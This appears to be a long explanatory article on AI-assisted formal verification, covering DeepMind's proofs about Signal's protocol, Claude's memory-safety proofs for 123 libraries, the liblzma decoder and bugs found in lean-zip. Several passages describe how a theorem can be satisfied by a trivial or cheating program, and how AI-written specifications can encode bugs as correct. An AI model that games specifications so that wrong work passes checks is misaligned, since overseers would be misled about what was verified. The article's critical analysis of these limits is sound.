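5. When Bob comes online, he receives Alice's public keys and the locked secret, and computes the same key.

An attacker who records the exchange today and breaks the Diffie–Hellman part with a quantum computer years later still lacks one of the inputs.

After that, the two phones keep changing their keys. In the simplest step, a phone applies a one-way function F to its current key:

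(kᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = F(kᵢ)

Here mᵢ encrypts message number i, and kᵢ₊₁ replaces kᵢ, which the phone deletes. Someone who steals today's key can't run F backwards to read yesterday's messages, a property called forward secrecy. But the thief could run F forwards and read all later messages. To prevent this, the phones regularly send each other new Diffie–Hellman public keys and mix the resulting secrets into their keys. If the thief no longer has access to either phone and doesn't interfere with the exchange, they can't compute the new keys. This recovery is called post-compromise security.

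Those two mechanisms form Signal's older Double Ratchet. The Triple Ratchet adds a third, which regularly mixes in post-quantum secrets. Post-quantum keys are much larger, so the phones send them in pieces.

### What the proofs establish

DeepMind's strongest results are computational proofs, which treat messages as strings of bits and allow the attacker to be any program that runs in a feasible time. Cryptographers usually define secrecy through a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is measured by how far its success rate exceeds one half. The proof shows how to turn any attacker on the protocol into an attacker on one of its building blocks, which gives a bound of this general form:

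advantage against the protocol ≤ N × (advantage against Diffie–Hellman + advantage against the cipher + …)

N grows with the number of sessions and messages. If nobody can break the building blocks with more than a negligible advantage, nobody can break the protocol either.

The team produced computational proofs about PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet, assuming that attackers have only ordinary computers. The proofs cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

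The result is narrower for quantum attackers. The team proved that the key from the opening exchange stays secret from an attacker who gets a quantum computer later. This is a symbolic proof, which assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key. The attacker may intercept, reorder and recombine messages but can't exploit a weakness in the cipher. An attacker who already has a quantum computer during the exchange could do more. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, PQXDH's specification still relies on a classical assumption to guarantee that Alice and Bob are who they claim to be.

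Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Researchers had already verified machine code, including individual cryptographic routines in assembly. The advance is linking the instructions to guarantees such as "a stolen key doesn't reveal earlier messages".

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that each low-level cryptographic component satisfies a contract. For example, the contract for a one-way function F might be that a call writes F of the input to a certain area of memory and leaves the rest of memory unchanged. The proofs rely on this contract without examining the instructions that compute F. A user therefore has to trust that the code computes F, and also that the mathematical function F is infeasible to reverse, which is a separate hardness assumption. Nobody can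 currently prove the hardness assumption, because a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

Proving that the code computes F is ordinary verification, and AI is already making it cheap. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers components of this kind, including ML-KEM (a post-quantum method) and HKDF (a function for deriving keys). Aeneas translates Rust into Lean, so the proofs are about source code. Agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated few dollars per line of Rust. Such proofs could replace DeepMind's contracts only if they covered the implementations that libsignal uses and someone also proved that the machine instructions match the source code.

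Components like these have bugs. Symbolic Software (2026) reported six vulnerabilities in the work of a developer of verified cryptography. The two it considered worst were in hpke-rs, an encryption library that part of Signal's code depends on. One made the library reuse a number that it should use only once, and the other broke forward secrecy. This is one side of an angry dispute, though Symbolic Software says the developer later adopted its fixes. hpke-rs may not be part of the program that DeepMind verified, but a proof that assumed hpke-rs met its contract, without checking its code, would have held despite both bugs.

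The paper also excludes key generation. Every guarantee depends on private keys that an attacker can't guess. In 2008 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, disclosed that a change to their encryption software had left only about 32,000 possible keys of each type. An attacker could try them all, even if the protocol was sound.

The proofs also leave out most of the app. They cover setting up a session between two people and exchanging messages in it, but not group chats or how the app handles messages before encryption and after decryption. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a malicious version of the app with extra code that copies messages. The encryption would still work as proved. Something similar happened in 2025, when photographs showed a member of the US cabinet using a less secure imitation of Signal. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) addresses this wider problem by verifying and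 monitoring models of the Signal and WhatsApp apps.

### Two old bugs put back

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they analysed, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. This result doesn't show that the proofs would expose a real fault, because a specification that is too weak would also produce a successful proof and no bugs. seL4's proof, by contrast, exposed 144 bugs.

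To test for this, DeepMind's team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed and compiled the result. For each buggy program, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, because a prover can also fail when a theorem is true but difficult. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* describes the outcome as such a failure.

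The test shows that the theorems are not true of every program. A theorem can be true of every program by accident if its assumptions contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, "If 0 = 1, then Signal is secure" is easy to prove for any version of the code. Refuting a whole theorem, including its assumptions, means finding a case in which all the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails. If the agents did this, the assumptions can't be contradictory for the programs in the test.

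But two bugs are a small sample, and they test only the symbolic theorems, not the computational theorems that provide most of the guarantees. Both bugs were also public, so information about them may have guided the people and models that wrote the specifications. A harder test would use bugs chosen by outsiders who had not seen the specifications. Another option is mutation testing, in which software makes hundreds of small random changes to a program and testers count how many of the harmful ones violate a theorem. But mutation testing can't reveal a security goal that nobody thought to write down.

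### The lines that people have to trust

The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics that Lean can't check for faithfulness. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. For seL4 the ratio is about one to 41, counting the 4,900 lines of its abstract specification against 200,000 lines of proof, but this leaves out its model of C.

A lower share of trusted lines doesn't make a proof safer. If agents wrote the same proofs at twice the length, the share would halve, but what people have to trust would stay the same. The developers who used Aeneas found AI-written proofs wordier than human ones. The total number of lines is also uncertain, because the summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines".

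The 26,000 lines are a better measure of the burden on readers. They are more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification. Assuming one expert reads 100 lines an hour, reading them all would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took.

DeepMind's team found that most of its effort went into specifications rather than proofs. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". This could already be expected from seL4's figures, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of specification.

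Forward secrecy shows why security is hard to specify. Old messages can't all stay secret whatever the attacker steals, because anyone who steals the key to a message can read it. So the specification has to list the thefts that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem is false if the specification excludes too few. But if it excludes every conversation in which the attacker has stolen anything, Lean will still accept a proof of the theorem, which is then true but almost worthless.

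Real code has to handle complications that a description on paper can leave out. For example, messages may arrive out of order, so a phone has to keep the keys for missing messages for a while instead of deleting them at once. A working messaging app would therefore not meet a specification that required immediate deletion. The researchers remark that writing specifications for real code also turned out to test the published literature on these protocols.

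### What the four weeks leave out

DeepMind contrasts its four weeks with the years that expert teams used to need, but four weeks of calendar time can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years of labour. If all nine people named on the paper had worked full time for those weeks, they would have spent about 0.7 person-years. This is a rough estimate, because others may have contributed and the framework also took work to build. The team also had a head start from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work. DeepMind did the project for free and has not disclosed what the computing cost, so outsiders can't tell what a similar proof would cost another developer.

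The proofs also need upkeep. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Those proofs cover much less, mainly that the code won't crash, but they are rechecked automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and the engineers get an alert if something breaks. Proofs about a binary are harder to maintain, because even a new version of the compiler can rearrange the instructions while the source stays the same. The 1.2 million lines about the protocol might still work after such a change, but agents would have to repair or rewrite many of the 5.3 million lines about machine code.

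Proofs about the source code avoid that problem but require trusting the compiler. Signal is also taking this approach in a project called Signal Shot, which uses Aeneas to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean. Its partners include Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation (Lean FRO, 2026). According to the Beneficial AI Foundation, the plan is to verify the protocols and the individual functions separately and then connect them.

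## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries and what they cover

For Signal, DeepMind's team needed about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions to verify one program in depth. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, had proved a modest property of many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. One is that a test program built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

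A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, such as the bytes just past the end of an array. Ruling these errors out matters a lot in C and C++, because they make up about 70% of the serious security flaws at organisations such as Microsoft, according to *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026).

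### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, a method called fuzzing. A library can't run by itself, so developers write a small test program that passes each input to it. In C, the core of a test program for an image library might look like this:

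```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decode_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Here `data` points to the input and `size` is its length. The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. The test doesn't check the decoded image and fails only if something crashes, so it already implies the specification that no input should crash the program.

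Claude turned tests like this into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in the 123 libraries don't crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Simplified, the theorem about memory errors has this form:

for every input of at most N bytes, running program P on that input never causes a memory error

Fuzzing can't establish this even for a tiny N. There are about 72 quadrillion possible seven-byte inputs, and a fuzzer trying a million per second would need more than 2,000 years to test them all.

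A proof covers all inputs at once by using facts that hold for every input. Suppose a decompressor counts the free bytes left in its output buffer and subtracts 1 whenever it writes a byte. If the counter is an unsigned 32-bit number, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4,294,967,295. The program then acts as if it has four gigabytes free and writes past the end of the buffer. To rule this out, the prover needs the invariant that the counter always equals the free space, and must show that the program checks for zero before every subtraction. If an input can make the program skip that check, the theorem is false and no proof exists.

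As with Signal, the theorems are about machine instructions, in this case for RISC-V, an open processor design much simpler to model than the x86 chips in most PCs. Rocq checked the proofs, which were too long for anyone to read. Smith's figure of 180 million lines averages about 1.5 million per library, seven times the length of the original seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. The two figures may cover different files, since projects like this generate a lot of text automatically.

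### Bugs that Claude had to fix first

In some cases Claude found a bug, patched the library and then proved the theorem about the patched version. RBC-Ukraine reports hundreds of hidden bugs, which would average more than one per library, though they may not be spread evenly.

Some of these bugs had escaped tests for years. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression, much as in the example above. Another, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers usually limit input size and memory so they can run many tests quickly. Claude also found an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order in which a program handles its open files, and a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser.

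Like the two bugs that DeepMind put back into Signal, these bugs are good evidence that the theorems have real content. But anyone who uses an older release still has the bugs. The figure of 123 counts only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate. OSS-Fuzz tests more than a thousand projects, and the ones with finished proofs may well be among the easier ones.

### What the size limit and the test program leave out

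The image decoder's bug also shows why the size limit matters. With a limit of one megabyte, the theorem would have been true of the faulty decoder.

Even with a small limit on file size, the theorem covers many bugs that involve large numbers. A file of a few dozen bytes can declare an image 32,768 pixels wide and high. At four bytes per pixel, the decoder needs 2³² bytes, which a 32-bit variable stores as 0, so a program that doesn't check for overflow reserves no memory for the pixels but writes them anyway. The theorem covers this case because the file is small. It doesn't cover bugs that appear only after the program has read a lot of data. A developer could rule those out by making the application reject any file above the limit, if the limit is high enough for the files people want to open.

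The proof also covers only the code that runs when the test program calls certain functions in a certain order with certain settings. An application might choose other options, reuse a decoder after an error, or pass the library the wrong buffer length. It might also run several threads at once, while the verified programs have only one.

The proofs also cover a different platform from the one most people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, when the program starts. The verified programs instead have a smaller C library, musl, built into the binary. Much of the assurance probably carries over, since a check missing from the source code tends to be missing on every processor, but the theorem doesn't,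 because the instructions are different. In Leip's example, the routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, 4 of them branches. The version that glibc selects for one x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

Leip's team, from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, has started on the harder platform. They proved in Lean that a security property holds throughout the run of an x86 program with glibc built in. The theorem assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

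Because of conditions like these, Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of talking about "formally verified software". This is good advice for the 123 libraries, because code with no memory errors can still produce wrong output every time. For example, an image decoder that ignored its input and always returned a black square would satisfy the theorem.

### Why one property can serve every library

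The property doesn't mention images, XML or anything else that a particular library is for, which makes it both weak and easy to scale. To state it for another library, Claude only has to change the program P and perhaps the limit N. Experts can review the general statement, and the models of RISC-V and Linux that it relies on, once for all the libraries. A mistake in those models would also affect every library, so reviewers' time is best used there.

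Proving functional correctness requires a new specification for each library. For an XML parser, someone has to define which documents are valid and what the parser should produce from them. That work doesn't help specify an image decoder, where someone has to define how the compressed bytes determine each pixel. If each of the 123 libraries needed a specification as long as seL4's, at 4,900 lines, people would have about 600,000 lines to review, even if AI wrote them. At 100 lines an hour, that would take one person roughly three working years.

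A few other tasks have a specification that works for every case. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated 1,276 items from Rocq into Lean. A tool automatically generated a correctness specification for each translation, which is possible because a translation is correct if it matches the original. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three months to translate everything and two and a half years to verify it. It concludes that verified software can scale without extra human oversight for each task. That seems right for porting or speeding up a program that people already trust, but a new program has no original to compare it with.

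Another advantage of proving a property of a whole program is that nobody has to review the contracts for individual functions, which state what each function requires and what it guarantees. The prover has to write contracts for many of the functions, as intermediate steps in the proof. If Claude writes one that the code doesn't meet, Rocq rejects the proof. But if people verify functions one at a time, the contracts are part of the final theorems, and a contract that requires too much can make a theorem useless.

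### People in charge of the contracts: the liblzma decoder

Shlyakhtun and colleagues applied the function-by-function approach to liblzma, the compression library behind the xz format. In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in the library's releases. That attack used the build process, so a proof about the decoder's code would not have stopped it.

The team verified 22 functions of the decoder in Rocq. Their theorems are about the C source code and cover more than memory safety. For each function, people wrote a model of what it should compute. The theorem guarantees that if the function finishes, its result matches the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the function finishes.

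Claude's agents wrote the proofs but were not allowed to change the models or contracts on their own. When an agent concluded that a goal was unprovable, it had to stop, explain why and propose one specific change, which a person then accepted or rejected.

One such case involved how the decoder handles a stream of compressed and uncompressed chunks. The invariant for its main loop allowed a state in which the decoder was halfway through preparing for a compressed chunk but was about to copy an uncompressed one. The proof required this state to be impossible. The agent traced the C code, found that the program never reaches the state, and proposed a stronger invariant that excludes it. The person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved the change. Agents then had to prove the new condition at nine places in the code. In the seL4 project, people had to both notice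 and fix such problems themselves.

The hardest function, `lzma_decode`, has 338 lines of C. Proving it took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days, and the proof is 183,268 lines long. That is about 540 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4, but repetition greatly inflates the figure. The C code relies heavily on abbreviations that expand to 1,934 lines before verification begins, and about 42% of the lines in the main proof files belong to blocks that appear word for word in several places. The project also contains 775,768 lines of automatically generated statements, so the same work could be reported as 180,000 lines or as a million, which is a reason to distrust line counts as a measure of progress. Shlyakhtun and colleagues did not record how many hours people spent on reviews or compare the project with a team working without AI, so it isn't possible to tell from their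 figures how much labour the agents saved.

The theorems also have gaps that a summary could easily hide:

- The verification tool doesn't support some features of C, so the team rewrote parts of the decoder, including a loop that the original program can enter at several points. To apply the result to the released library, someone has to show that the two versions behave alike.
- The proofs assume that the functions for reserving and freeing memory meet their contracts.
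- The work exposed a fault that the main theorem then leaves out. A program may call the decoder with no input at all, and the code then does arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard leaves undefined. The contract for `lzma_decode` simply excludes this call.

The last gap shows that a contract can hide a problem by excluding an awkward call, which a theorem about a whole program can't do if the program makes that call.

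Cryptographic code falls between liblzma and the 123 libraries. The Rust-to-Lean project Aeneas produced its 5,100 theorems partly because such code is unusually easy to specify. A standard encryption function already has a mathematical definition that every library implementing it can use. Rust's compiler also rules out most memory errors, so the main task left is to prove functional correctness.

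Another 2026 project, Lean Squad, reported over 1,200 theorems across three codebases and found bugs in the process. But theorem counts are no easier to compare than line counts. Agents spent 70 days on one theorem about liblzma, while an arithmetic library may need hundreds of theorems with one-line proofs.

### How well models write specifications

To go beyond generic properties without using up experts' time, developers would have to let AI write the program-specific rules too. Anthropic has tested a closely related skill, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs from the database SQLite and three image and compression libraries. In a logic bug, a program breaks a rule specific to its purpose. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code. In some trials they also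 supplied the rule, and in others the model had to infer it from the code.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

The model could nearly always find the violation once it had the rule, so working out the rule seems to be the harder part. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because the rule is also a clue to where in the code to look.

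Newer models infer rules better. In code review without the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains some of the improvement, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that were unfamiliar to every model, while Opus 4.5 found one.

A missed rule does more damage in a specification than in a search for bugs. Suppose a program should reject files over 100 megabytes but by mistake accepts files one byte over that limit. A model that derives the specification from the code may write down the limit the code enforces. The proof then succeeds because the specification treats the bug as correct behaviour. The generic property avoids this problem because the rule against memory errors doesn't come from the code.

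*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a popular example in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's own software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real and the method useful, but they deny that such a run can establish that the code is correct, because the AI also produced the formal model and specification. Anyone can confirm a bug by reproducing it, but if the AI leaves a property out of the specification, no error message will show that it is missing.

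Human review is a remedy only if people can follow what they are reviewing. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise a research paper, people put more effort into the definitions and theorem statements than into the proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes Claude's definitions as sloppy code that worked but read poorly. The team spent most of its time revising them until an auditor could compare them with the research paper.

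People make mistakes in specifications too, and testing can catch some of them. Before attempting the main proof, the liblzma team ran the real decoder in a debugger, recorded its state before and after each call, and compared the results with their model. This led to six corrections. Such a comparison takes little effort and would work equally well for specifications that AI writes. But it finds only differences between the model and the program, so it misses mistakes they share unless the testers also have correct answers from another source.

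According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Antithesis, a software-testing company run by Will Wilson, had a similar experience when it spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its tests then found more defects in the verified code.

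## The lean-zip library and the bugs found outside its proofs

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data, in Lean and proved the new version correct. In April, Kiran Gopinathan, a programming languages researcher, had another AI agent try to break it. Over more than 105 million test runs, the agent found two bugs, both in code that the proofs didn't cover.

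### How Claude rewrote zlib

Kim Morrison of Lean FRO ran the project with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude proved the main properties as theorems.
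4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. This work was unfinished when the essay appeared on February 28.

Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the work took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long. In *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, CC (2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions between February 19 and April 22. The two accounts are compatible if the main theorem came early and the agents kept extending the library.

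DEFLATE replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies, then gives common symbols shorter codes. The result is a string of bits, which the compressor pads to fill the last byte. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for the agents on the project, explains how to prove that the decoder recovers the data. For each part f of a decoder that works on lists of bits, the agents prove a lemma of this form:

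if f(bits) = (result, rest), then f(bits + suffix) = (result, rest + suffix)

Here + joins two lists. The lemma means that f reads only its own share of the bits, so whatever follows can't change the result. The agents can therefore prove that each piece decodes correctly by itself and then join the pieces, and the padding at the end doesn't affect the decoding. They do this separately for each of the library's compression methods and combine the results into one theorem.

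### What the main theorem guarantees

With shorter names, the main theorem of February looks like this:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (small : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

If data is smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), compressing it at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original.

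The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. Lean has to know that a recursive function stops, and one way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that drops at every step. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early, and Claude chose a limit that made this easy. De Moura thought a human engineer would have removed the limit. By June, Lean FRO was presenting a version in which the caller sets the maximum output size. This cap is useful because it protects against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size.

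The theorem is weaker than it looks. Consider a library that doesn't compress at all:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, so decompressing the "compressed" data gives back the original. The main theorem is true of this library and takes one line to prove.

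Some of lean-zip's other theorems rule out the copying library. These theorems are about the structure of the output, and they show that the compressor produces bits the separate DEFLATE decoder can read. In DEFLATE, the first bit marks whether a block is the last one, and the next two give its type, with type 3 unused. The letter "w" is stored as 01110111, and DEFLATE reads the bits of a byte from right to left. The decoder therefore reads a copied text that begins with "w" as a last block of type 3 and rejects it. Another theorem in the guide doesn't rule out copying. It shows that the compressor's output consists of some content bits followed by fewer than eight bits of padding, which a copy satisfies with no padding. zlib's test suite would also have exposed the copying library immediately.

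A subtler cheat would be to use DEFLATE's "stored" method at every level. This method puts a short header in front of the uncompressed data, and the resulting files would be valid and the main theorem true. According to the guide, lean-zip's theorems exclude this too, because they tie each level to its own method. But a valid encoding needn't be small, so benchmarks are needed to measure how well lean-zip compresses. Nobody could prove that a compressor shrinks every file, because there are fewer files shorter than n bytes than files of exactly n bytes. Shrinking all the files of n bytes would give two of them the same compressed form, and the decompressor couldn't tell which to return.

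All of this relies on the formal description of DEFLATE being right. Senjak (2018) had written one in Rocq after finding the official standard hard to read. Nobody can prove that such a description matches a document in English, so Senjak tested the Rocq version on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compressors.

The main theorem also covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, but an attacker can send the decompressor anything. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a theorem that covers hostile input, for a decoder that lean-zip inspired. The decoder reads Zstandard, a newer compression format, by moving between numbered states in a table. Each state specifies how many bits to read and a baseline to add to them, and the sum is the number of the next state. In a 16-state example, state 2 reads two bits and has baseline 4,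 so it leads to a state between 4 and 7. The theorem guarantees that for every state and any bits, the next state is in the table, so an attacker who controls the bits can't make the decoder jump outside it. Language models proved this and three related properties in about 20 minutes, although they had to change some of the code that builds the table.

### The two bugs

Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes the test. He removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, so that the agent, also Claude, wouldn't give up early after learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and archive unpacking, using tools that detect memory errors in a running program. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818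 runs, four inputs caused crashes.

One bug is a denial of service, which lets an attacker crash the program. A ZIP archive has a header that gives the compressed size of each file inside. lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive can list a file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), which makes lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

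The archive parser had no theorems, so this bug doesn't contradict anything the agents had proved. A short specification would have been suitable, stating that the parser never requests more bytes than remain in the archive. But someone has to think of that specification, and it doesn't follow from the requirement that decompressing returns the original.

The other bug is a heap buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in Lean's runtime. The runtime is the C++ code that reserves memory, reads files and does similar jobs for every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, it reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, much as the oversized image's memory request wrapped around to 0. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads the file into them as if there were room for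 n.

A crafted 156-byte archive triggers the overflow through the same unchecked number in the header. A check in the parser would have blocked this route but left the fault in place for other Lean programs. Gopinathan reproduced the overflow in five lines of Lean without lean-zip, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean's developers had a fix pending when he published.

The proofs could not have caught this overflow because the theorems are about lean-zip's source code. In Lean's logic a byte array can have any length, and creating one always succeeds. Limited memory and 64-bit sizes matter only when the program runs, and there the user has to trust the compiler and the runtime. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries cover whole binaries, so they would have had to account for a function like this one.

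The overflow is a bug in Lean's runtime, not a soundness bug in its kernel. The round-trip theorem remains true, and fixing the runtime requires no change to its proof. Gopinathan later helped isolate a kernel soundness bug as well, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

### What the agent did not find

Claude found no buffer overflows, reads outside an array, uses of memory that the program had already released, or other memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip. Claude had no information about the proofs, and it called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

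This is good evidence for Lean as a programming language, but weaker evidence for the round-trip theorem. Lean manages memory automatically and either checks array positions or requires a proof that they are valid, so an unverified program in Lean would also avoid most of these errors. The tools that Gopinathan lists detect crashes and memory errors, but a program can return the wrong data without causing either. A fuzzer would detect that only if it also compared the output with the original.

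### Two earlier studies of bugs in verified software

Researchers had seen a similar pattern before AI wrote any proofs. Gopinathan compares his result with tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler. CompCert's first verified version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, according to *CompCert4Lean*.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and runs the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith found more than 325 bugs across all the compilers. In CompCert it found six that produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C source. Two more came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a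 number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that don't exist, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Csmith found no wrong code in the next version in six years of processor time.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. By reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Of these, eleven were in the handwritten code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

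| Software | Verified code | Unverified code around it | Specification or machine model | Tools or runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2011), leaving out a few crashes | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (2017) | 0 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CompCert's zero is the most impressive result because Csmith is good at finding errors in the parts of a compiler that optimise code. It found many in those parts of the other compilers but none in CompCert's, which its developers had verified.

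### Did the proof fail?

On one reading, lean-zip's proof failed to deliver what its users would expect. Someone who opens a hostile archive runs the whole program, so a fault in the runtime affects them too. Gopinathan took Lean FRO's announcement to mean that the library was correct from end to end and free of implementation bugs. The rewrite also introduced a new risk, because the original zlib doesn't use Lean's runtime and its users were never exposed to this overflow.

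On the other reading, the proof held and the remaining bugs were in code it didn't cover. CC describes this as "vulnerabilities relocate", meaning that each layer developers verify pushes attackers to the layer above or below. The bugs themselves didn't move, since the runtime had contained the overflow all along and an unverified lean-zip would have had the same parser. Verification changes where an attacker or tester should look. De Moura's essay had named parsers and runtimes among the software that people still need to verify, and had acknowledged a real gap between lean-zip and a fully verified system.

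The second reading is right about the theorem, but it doesn't justify calling the whole library verified. In March 2026, the front page of kim-em's *lean-zip* repository described functions for ZIP and tar archives and links to the C versions of zlib and Zstandard. It also listed two known weaknesses, including one that an attacker on the same machine could exploit while lean-zip unpacks an archive. It didn't list any theorems, so users couldn't tell from that page which functions the proofs covered.

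De Moura also goes too far when he writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". If the checker is sound, nobody can game the proof of a fixed theorem, but the theorem itself can be gamed, as the copying library shows. His essay makes the better point that trying to prove something exposes hidden assumptions. This happens only for code that someone tries to prove something about, which is why the missing check in the archive parser went unnoticed.

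The boundaries of verified systems are at least small enough to test heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing them, and it could automatically detect 13 of their 16 bugs. Amazon's developers test a different boundary in Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They prove theorems about a model in Lean but run a separate program written in Rust, so the product doesn't use Lean's runtime. Pant reports that they run about 100 million random tests every night to check that the model and the program agree. That is nearly as many tests as Gopinathan's agent ran in total.

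## The four colour theorem and how computer proofs came to be accepted

Few people will ever read the proofs about seL4, Signal or lean-zip. In 1976, Appel and Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, and mathematicians had to decide for the first time whether to accept a proof that nobody could read in full. Francis Guthrie had conjectured in 1852 that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour.

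### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for every smaller map. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest counterexample can't exist, using two ideas from a flawed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879.

The first idea is reducibility. An arrangement of countries, or configuration, is reducible if it can't occur in the smallest counterexample. For example, a country with three neighbours is reducible. If the smallest counterexample contained one, merging it into a neighbour would give a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for it, and the map isn't a counterexample.

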